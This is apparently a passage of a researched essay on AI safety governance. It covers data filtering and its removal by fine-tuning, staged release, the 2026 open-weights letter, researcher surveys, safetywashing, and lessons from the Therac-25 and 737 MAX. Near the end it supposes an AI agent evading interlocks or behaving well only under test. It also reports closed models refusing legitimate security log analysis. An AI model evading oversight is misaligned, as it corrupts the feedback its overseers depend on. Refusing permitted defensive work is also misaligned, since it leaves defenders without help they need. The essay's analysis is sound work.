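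Ten thousand steps are also cheaper than they sound. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to use it. In their own test, on models trained on protein sequences instead of text, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. An attacker could restore the largest model's lost ability for $47 to $79.

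Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence to filtering. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step that adjusted the model to predict medical text worse. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is 20 times as many, but only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. More hopefully, the advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. If this continued in much larger models, the protection might become expensive to remove, but a billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

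*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which keeps the knowledge but makes it removable. The method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and trains the model so that most of what it learns about the subject is stored there. A developer could give the full model to a biosecurity laboratory and publish a version without the module. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as leaving the subject out of training. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used the method in its products.

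Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that filtering works best on whole fields of science. It works badly on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Nobody knows whether it can remove knowledge of how to attack computers without also removing knowledge of how to defend them, since the two largely overlap. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that later fine-tuning of image generators on entirely safe pictures still made unsafe output more common.

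Filtering also does little for alignment, because a model that has never read about viruses can still deceive its users. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights increases that risk. Open weights may help with alignment by letting more people study it, but the safeguards researchers are developing for open models mostly protect against criminals.

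Openness could help most with the filtering itself, which companies do in private. EleutherAI, the nonprofit laboratory that led the *Deep Ignorance* study, complains in its summary that no developer explains how it filters, how much it removes or what difference that makes. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet to protect trade secrets and because they worry about copyright. A rule requiring them to publish their methods would be easy to obey, but it would have to overcome both motives.

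### Release in tiers

Since nobody can recall a model once it is published, some researchers want developers to open models gradually. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should need more evidence of safety before publishing riskier models. Developers might give only approved researchers access to the most capable models, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank release data only to scientists they have checked.

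Tse and colleagues turn this into three zones. A developer publishes a green model in full, releases a yellow one in stages or to selected users, and holds back a red one. To choose the zone, testers should compare what a well-equipped attacker could make the model do after modifying it with what people can already do using other tools. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.AI followed roughly this procedure with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, customers then used it through the company's own service, and Z.AI released the weights last.

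Staged release is a sensible way to handle a decision that can't be reversed, and if the model turns out to be harmless, the public has only had to wait. But it is also a rule about who may have the software, so it conflicts with the principle of clause 5 during the restricted stage. Staged release is voluntary too, and Özcan and colleagues describe how one company can hold back a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with few checks. Z.AI helped write the rules it would apply to itself, so outsiders have to trust its choice of colour.

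### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and the Trump administration considered restricting American access to such models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, circulated an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. By 2 August 235 companies had signed, with OpenAI and Google among the later ones (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), but Anthropic did not sign.

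Much of the letter is an economic argument that open weights make AI cheaper, help start-ups, keep customers from depending on one supplier and strengthen American industry. These may be excellent reasons to publish a model, but they don't show whether it is safe. The signatories also ask the government for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and for investment in shared data and testing tools, so they don't reject policy.

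Its safety case has two main parts. First, outsiders can find faults in open models, while closed ones can fail without anyone outside noticing. This is true, but finding a fault in a published model doesn't remove it from the copies. Second, defenders need models as good as the attackers' models. Hugging Face had just been forced to use open models to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents, because closed commercial models refused the work on security grounds, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. A closed company could solve this by giving known defenders special access, but Hugging Face needed help at once.

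The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights after release, but they still want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a company can withdraw its product, but the protections may come too late for a model that nobody can withdraw.

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes a better argument against banning Chinese models in particular. A ban would make it harder for American researchers to examine the models while leaving them available to everyone else. The organisation prefers labelling and evaluation, and it cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with the thousands of altered models that Casper and colleagues describe. Users do trick closed models into misbehaving, but the company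 running the model can notice, close the account and fix the fault.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy American models at industrial scale by training on their answers, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

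He disagreed with the letter about defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a good enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years. This seems right, and it suggests that whether openness helps defenders depends on the subject. Programmers can repair software within days of learning about a flaw, so shared tools may favour defenders there, but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. Amodei thought tests before release should settle such questions. The same test would be harder on open developers, though, because a company that publishes weights can't rely on filters and customer checks when its model fails, as a company with a closed model can. That may be fair if the danger is real, but it would also help Anthropic's business.

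Commercial interest predicts most of the positions. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody can download. OpenAI fits this pattern less well. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it on Anthropic's side two days before the letter appeared, and it still earned its money mainly from closed models when it signed. Signing required little of it, however, since the letter committed nobody to publishing anything.

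No general ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist. Even so, the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers in December to preserve access, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

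American open-weight developers are also exempt from the government's new testing programme. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the guidelines ask only the makers of the most capable closed American models to submit them for voluntary tests before release. This might be defensible while American open models are well behind the closed ones. If they catch up, the exemption will cover models that are as capable as the closed ones but that, unlike them, a company can't withdraw after release.

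## What surveys and headcounts show about AI researchers

Chief executives, people who sign open letters and people who comment on forums are a poor guide to what most AI researchers think. Several teams have surveyed large numbers of researchers. Most of those invited didn't respond, and even the results published in 2025 and 2026 come from questions asked in 2024, when AI was much weaker. Still, the surveys give little support to the idea that AI researchers as a group reject regulation.

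### Trust in governments and companies

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how much they trusted various organisations to manage AI in the public interest. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. They distrusted particular institutions, and some of the organisations they trusted most make rules.

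McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, asked American AI experts whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. More of them chose "not far enough", and 21% weren't sure. Yet 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

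These answers are consistent, because someone can expect officials to write a clumsy law and still prefer it to no law. One expert who worked at a nonprofit told the interviewers that too much regulation would leave the country behind but that having no guardrails was "wild". Many American experts seem to doubt the government's competence, but far fewer seem to reject rules outright.

The same survey offers a fairly weak test of the theory that engineers distrust rules because rules cost their employers money. If that were the main reason, experts in private companies should have less confidence in government regulation than academics do, but the two groups held similar views. The test is weak because the question was about the government's ability and didn't mention any rule that would hurt a particular employer. The groups did differ in their views of companies, with 60% of the academics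 lacking confidence in them, compared with 39% of the people who worked for one.

### Whether to regulate now

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the view that technical work should come first from the view that policy does harm. It covered only AI systems that can feel or perceive, which few researchers think exist yet. Of the researchers who answered, 68% agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now. Government regulation of such systems now was favoured by 41% and opposed by 40%. Two thirds opposed a government ban, but 78% rejected the statement that governments should never regulate.

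These researchers appear to want engineers to start immediately and legislators to follow later, but the subject makes it hard to generalise. The median researcher put the chance that such systems existed in 2024 at 1%, which is a good reason to postpone a law about them but not a law about chatbots that give medical advice. The statement about safeguards also did not specify the risks. The US public was less patient, with 66% in favour of immediate regulation.

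The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers AI in general but has fewer questions about law. It found that two thirds of researchers thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. This could indicate support for liability law, although some may have meant only moral responsibility. When researchers were asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 4% of the answers concerned regulation, a category that combines worries about too much regulation with worries about too little. About 3% concerned existential risk and another 4% concerned alignment and control.

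About a quarter of the answers concerned what people do with AI, such as committing crimes with it or trusting it blindly. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out that this fits with recent calls to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. But someone who fears misuse may still want to regulate developers, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

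Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten of the same respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

Support for safety research has grown among AI researchers. In 2016, 49% of those in one survey thought society should prioritize it more. The figure was 68% in a 2019 survey by Zhang's team and 70% in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. These answers can't show whether researchers prefer engineering to policy, because the question's definition of safety research included policy research.

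| Survey | When | Whom they invited | Answers | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 582 | 6% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on a preprint site | 4,260 | 4% |
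| McClain and colleagues | August to October 2024 | US authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | 13% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they emailed.

None of these surveys compares researchers' views of regulation country by country. O'Donovan and colleagues had respondents in 92 countries but only checked whether British researchers differed from the rest, and found no substantial difference. About 8% of those who gave a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China, and they had to answer in English. A comparison would be useful because the general public's trust in regulation varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of people in the United States and 81% in Singapore trust their own government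 to regulate AI responsibly. If researchers' views vary nearly as much, a sample drawn mostly from America and Europe reveals little about researchers in Chinese laboratories.

### Why signatures are not a survey

More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow AI down, more than answered some of these surveys. But the letter gave people no way to record disagreement, and nobody knows how many employees read it and decided not to sign. Signatures were public, so some people may not have signed because they feared their employer, and others may have signed because their friends did.

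Surveys have a milder form of the same problem, since people choose whether to answer. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center report that includes McClain and colleagues' survey, warns in its methodology that the experts' answers are "only representative of the views of experts who responded". But a survey can record disagreement, and its designers can avoid drawing mainly people with strong opinions. Dreksler and colleagues left the topic out of their invitations and paid each researcher the equivalent of $50, so people with strong opinions about machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. Letters are signed by people with strong opinions, and a signature is better evidence that a person cares enough about a position to defend it in public.

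### Does anyone think engineering is enough?

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on safeguards for open-weight models, argued in a 2025 essay that AI safety is a never-ending institutional challenge. He thought alignment could be enough only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems, and if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared alignment to nuclear engineering. Nuclear technology now does almost exactly what its owners want, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war. Casper suggested that the safety community concentrates on alignment partly because its members trained to solve well-posed technical problems. He also thought AI companies benefited when people feared the AI more than the companies.

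Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that hardly anybody holds the view Casper was attacking. He wrote that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races "all the time these days". He asked Casper for an example and could suggest only "Dario Amodei maybe?" Amodei has now asked for binding laws, so he is no longer a good example.

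Casper answered that he was more interested in what people do than in what they say, and that most researchers working on interpretability, deception and similar topics act as if technical work were sufficient. Byrnes thought this was circular, because a group chosen for doing technical work will of course be doing technical work. He gave the example of dangerous viruses, where some people have to invent secure laboratories and others have to persuade scientists to use them, and said that the inventors don't show contempt for the persuaders by working on the invention. Another participant worked on technical safety because they thought it was the best use of their skills, but gave almost all their donations to governance.

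One participant came close to the sufficiency claim. They argued that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so AI systems much more capable than today's humans would make most current worries about institutions obsolete. The participant still accepted that handing over to such systems would not be purely a technical problem.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about beliefs, and the surveys support it. Casper's point about conduct is harder to dismiss, because a division of labour works only if somebody does the other half of the job, and that depends on how many people and how much money each half gets.

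### People and money

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical safety work. He listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many relevant staff each had. This method misses people who do similar work under another name, such as a professor of software reliability or an official who inspects medical devices. For 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. If both estimates are roughly right, the number of technical workers doubled in three years and the number of non-technical workers grew fivefold.

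These counts go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic alone moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, equal to about a sixth of McAleese's technical total.

Spending is harder to measure than headcount because AI companies, which employ many of the technical researchers, rarely publish what they spend on safety. Byrnes guessed that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, spent about as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment, but he said he didn't know the ratio. Equal numbers of people wouldn't mean equal spending, since technical researchers need computing power and companies pay them very well.

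In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community behind much of this work, including its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another because people who share certain moral ideas recruit newcomers, decide which questions matter and reward the answers. Many of the ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes a common criticism that these ties made the field ideologically uniform and shut out outsiders.

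Ahmed's team also found that members of the community had spread into policy organisations as well as companies and universities, so the community presumably thinks policy is useful. The criticism is therefore less that the community neglects government than that it brings a narrow set of concerns to policy work. The community also seems to be a small part of AI research, since 3% of researchers are most worried about existential risk.

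### Safetywashing

Casper cited *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, as evidence that some of the community's technical work may have done little for safety. The study examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary progress in AI wouldn't improve anyway.

They gave each of dozens of language models a capability score that combined its results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they ranked the models by that score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means a model's capability score doesn't help predict its safety score.

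Scores on many of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and a model that knows more will usually do better on it, whether or not anyone has tried to make the model honest. A company could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on such benchmarks and present the gain in capability as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Scores on tests of whether users can trick a model into answering harmful requests depended much less on capability.

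A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable chatbots miss fewer medical emergencies, patients are safer. But the improvement would probably have come without any safety research, so it is a poor reason to fund more. Ren and colleagues wanted to reserve the term "AI safety" in machine learning for research goals that experiments can separate from general capability.

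Later work has found other weaknesses in the evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With only ten papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and nobody else checked how he classified the papers. He also found that nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. Researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that benchmarks often fail to capture what harm to people means in practice. One technical researcher in industry described an "obsession with a single metric" and called the usual scale from 0 to 100 totally arbitrary.

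### Distrust or habit

A researcher may choose benchmarks over interviews, or engineering over policy, because she distrusts the alternative, because she has learned only one way of working, or because that way gets her a job. Some evidence comes from Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research with human participants, such as experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's advice. People who write policy need this research, though it isn't policy work itself. One governance researcher told them that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

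The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others, and valued human methods less than the sociotechnical researchers did. But every group thought such research would be useful more often than it did any. On a scale from 0 to 4, the technical researchers rated lack of time as a barrier at 2.7, lack of funding at 2.1, and a preference not to do such research at 1.4. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another lost the grant for a planned study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000.

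Career concerns can also lead students to disguise or avoid work they don't distrust. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and artificial general intelligence was trying to include questions the student thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

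People may find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit a lack of interest. The sample also came mostly from an interdisciplinary conference, so it probably left out the least sympathetic engineers. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science. That looks like the indifference Erin Cech found among engineering students.

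If training and habit keep researchers out of policy, more of them should move into it when somebody offers jobs, money and a respectable career, whereas if they distrust policy itself, they should stay where they are. The rapid growth of governance work since 2022 supports the first explanation, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's decision to switch to governance after years of technical alignment work. But the growth would be much better evidence if McAleese's count distinguished engineers who changed direction from lawyers and political scientists who were never engineers.

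## Engineering accidents whose causes lay in the organisation

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada. Programming errors caused at least three of the overdoses. An older machine, the Therac-20, had one of the same errors but never hurt anyone, because separate circuits stopped its beam.

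### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, designed the Therac-25 to treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the equipment that turned the beam into evenly spread X-rays also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get an enormous dose.

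Older machines guarded against this with interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from starting unless everything is in place. AECL decided to give much of that job to software instead of duplicating all the hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a single programmer wrote the software and left very little documentation. A 1983 safety analysis ignored programming errors. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that the analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

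The first patient injured by the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that it had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible, and engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, told the hospital's physicist much the same. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. The company modified the switch and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a third injury, AECL answered that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The Yakima hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had believed the machine was safe partly because of the claimed improvement.

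In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed most changes made during that time. One part of the program therefore moved the turntable into position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed far too low a dose because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. Harmless stops were common, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get up, and he died five months later.

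AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce this fault either, and one of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks after the accident, the same error gave another patient in Tyler a fatal dose. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed, which he then had to explain to AECL.

The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position when a certain variable was zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to this variable, which was stored in a single byte. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass returned the variable to zero. An operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light. The patient should have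 received a radiation dose of 86 rads but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer and died in April of complications from the overdose.

Correcting the first error would have saved both patients in Tyler but not the man in Yakima. An interlock can protect patients from errors that nobody has found yet. Leveson and Turner describe a Therac-20 in Chicago that blew fuses whenever new students used it. A physicist there eventually traced the problem to the Tyler error, which the students triggered with their unusual typing. The error was only a nuisance on that machine because it had hardware interlocks.

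An interlock is also a technical repair, but AECL had already been advised to add one. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, before four of the six overdoses. AECL didn't install it. The check might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was apparently in the position the operator had chosen, but it should have prevented the last overdose. The regulator also wanted dose faults to force a complete reset, which could have spared the first Tyler patient a second dose. AECL only reduced how many times an operator could press the proceed key, from five to three.

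Canada had a rule, under a 1971 law, but the regulator had not yet enforced its demands when the next patients were hurt. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a notification that the machine was as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA did much better after the Tyler deaths. It sent AECL's repair plan back several times. After the last overdose, it insisted on a hardware interlock and told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the repairs were complete. Leveson and Turner call the response impressive, though they give much of the credit to the hospital physicists who found the faults. They also quote a physicist's proposal that an independent panel assess every new type of machine before anyone uses it. This rule would probably have had the best chance of preventing the overdoses, because a panel could have noticed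 the missing interlocks without finding any programming errors.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer now at MIT, later developed a general theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. In this theory, an accident happens when the controls on a system don't keep it within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works as its designers specified. Traditional methods instead treat an accident as a chain of failures and estimate how likely each part is to fail.

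A control loop has a controller, a process it controls, actions that change the process, and feedback about the result. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a room by switching a heater on and off, and its feedback is the temperature it measures. If someone puts a hot lamp under the thermostat, it measures the lamp's heat and leaves the heater off, so the room gets cold although nothing has broken. A controller also needs a model of the process's current state, and bad feedback makes that model wrong. The controller can then cause an accident by failing to act, acting unsafely, acting at the wrong time, or stopping an action too late or too soon.

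Leveson applies the same scheme to people and institutions, each of which controls the level below. The Therac-25 had at least five levels:

| Controller | Controlled process | Action | Feedback | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Beam and turntable | Start or stop the beam | Switches and radiation detectors | Settings didn't match, and overwhelmed detectors showed a low dose |
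| Operator | Treatment | Proceed, stop or reset | Screen, camera and intercom | In the first Tyler accident, the screen was misleading and the camera and intercom weren't working |
| AECL | Design and repair | Change the machine, warn hospitals | Hospital reports and lawsuits | Staff dismissed reports because they thought overdoses were impossible |
| Regulators | AECL | Demand changes | Mainly AECL's own reports | The FDA learned of the problem late, and AECL ignored Canadian demands |
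| US Congress | The FDA and reporting duties | Change the law | Auditors and the FDA | Hospitals had no legal duty to report accidents |

Correcting the program fixes only the problem in the first row. In 1990 Congress partly fixed the problem in the last row by requiring hospitals to report accidents to the FDA and the manufacturer. Leveson and Turner recount that government auditors had found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

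STAMP is better at explaining accidents than at setting priorities. After any accident, an investigator can find some control loop that a better organisation would have closed, but a company can't close every loop at once. Leveson is also suspicious of the probabilities that might help it choose. She writes in *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) that in every software accident she had studied, somebody had used a probabilistic assessment to convince managers that the accident couldn't happen. AECL's numbers show why she objects, but anyone choosing between precautions has to guess which dangers are more likely.

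Leveson's preferred example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average, and Leveson reports that it had not lost a SUBSAFE submarine in the 54 years since. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts one loss, the USS Scorpion, but says that the Navy had cut safety work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to sea faster. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE may not explain the whole drop in losses, but the comparison is still evidence that a strict organisational rule can work.

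### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. It was a more efficient version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and its larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft was pitched too steeply. Two sensors measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots couldn't recover. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

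MCAS did roughly what Boeing had specified, and the specification was dangerous. Unlike the Therac-25's software, it had no coding error that caused the accidents.

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It sold the MAX partly by promising that pilots of older 737s could switch to it after a short computer course, without expensive simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that congressional investigators found Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

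The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do many of the certification checks. This saves a regulator from employing an expert on every part of every aircraft, but in STAMP's terms it meant that the FAA got much of its feedback about Boeing from Boeing's own employees. After the crashes, the FAA asked a team drawn from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review the certification. The team found that too few FAA specialists worked on the project and that they knew too little about MCAS. According to Insurance Journal (2019), it also found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority.

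The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But the international reviewers, who had no obvious stake in American party politics, also found serious problems with the oversight.

A technical repair would probably have prevented both crashes, and Boeing's engineers were capable of making one, but they lacked the authority to insist on it. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors, both of which had been on the aircraft all along, and to push the nose down only once per event. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained that managers had rejected a system that might have detected the false readings, because of its cost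 and its possible effect on pilot training.

Boeing's organisational problems continued after it fixed MCAS. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight, though everyone survived. The panel came off because workers had not refitted four bolts.

The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says the aircraft's reliance on one sensor was contrary to an FAA requirement. If so, a rule that might have prevented the crashes already existed, and the FAA failed to enforce it. Boeing and the FAA, however, suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they were right, complying with the regulations was not enough to make the aircraft safe.

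The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) warns that a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. The international team examined the rule that lets a manufacturer recertify a modified aircraft without reassessing the parts that the changes don't affect. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure, which worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. The training requirements may have made things worse, because they gave Boeing a reason to make a new system look like a small one.

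But they would also have to explain aviation's overall record. The same reviewers point out that in recent years there had been about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. Better engineering explains part of that record, but it is still hard to conclude that certification does more harm than good.

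After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, but let it keep flying. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. No law required the agency to ground an aircraft with such an estimate. If one had, the 157 people killed in the second crash, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, would probably have lived.

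### From machines to AI

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson (2023) applied this kind of argument to AI in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which treats the machine, its users, the company and its incentives as one system, could limit the dangers. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

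In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws directly on Leveson to argue that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. The Therac-25's software was very reliable, working tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. An accurate face-recognition system can help a government persecute people. Flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Testing a model alone therefore can't establish that people will be safe when they use it.

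Dobbe sensibly concludes that simpler models will often be better where lives are at stake, but also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, which is too strong. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe in every setting, but a model that refuses to help make nerve gas is safer in almost all of them than one that helps.

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward employees for the wrong things, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components add up to a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. Their examples include nuclear power, banking, spaceflight, the Therac-25 and Boeing. One AI case is an American health-care model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system spent less on them, even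 though the model's developers were worried about bias.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a remedy that software companies already use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that "error budget", engineers can delay new features. An AI company could set a similar limit for dangerous behaviour. But reliability helps a company keep its customers, whereas delaying a model may help its competitors. They accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, regulation has to bind the company. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause supports this view.

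A regulator would then face the FAA's problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the European Union's AI Act largely leaves developers of general-purpose models to evaluate their own risks. It cites political scientists who argue that companies lack the independence to monitor themselves, even if they are sincere. Other scholars think there is no realistic alternative, because the companies have most of the expertise. The 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator can use a company's experts but needs enough of its own to know when not to believe them.

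Famous disasters are a biased sample, however. Many organisations rush work and discourage bad news without killing anyone, and these rarely become case studies. The disasters show that organisational failures can defeat good engineering, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens.

The best objection to the comparison is that a capable AI agent, unlike an aircraft or an electron beam, can pursue goals and might look for a way around an interlock. A misaligned model could also behave well whenever it recognised a test, which would corrupt the feedback that STAMP depends on. In both accidents the necessary technique already existed, but the organisation failed to use it. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model trustworthy when it is unobserved, patient managers and independent inspectors can't make it trustworthy either.

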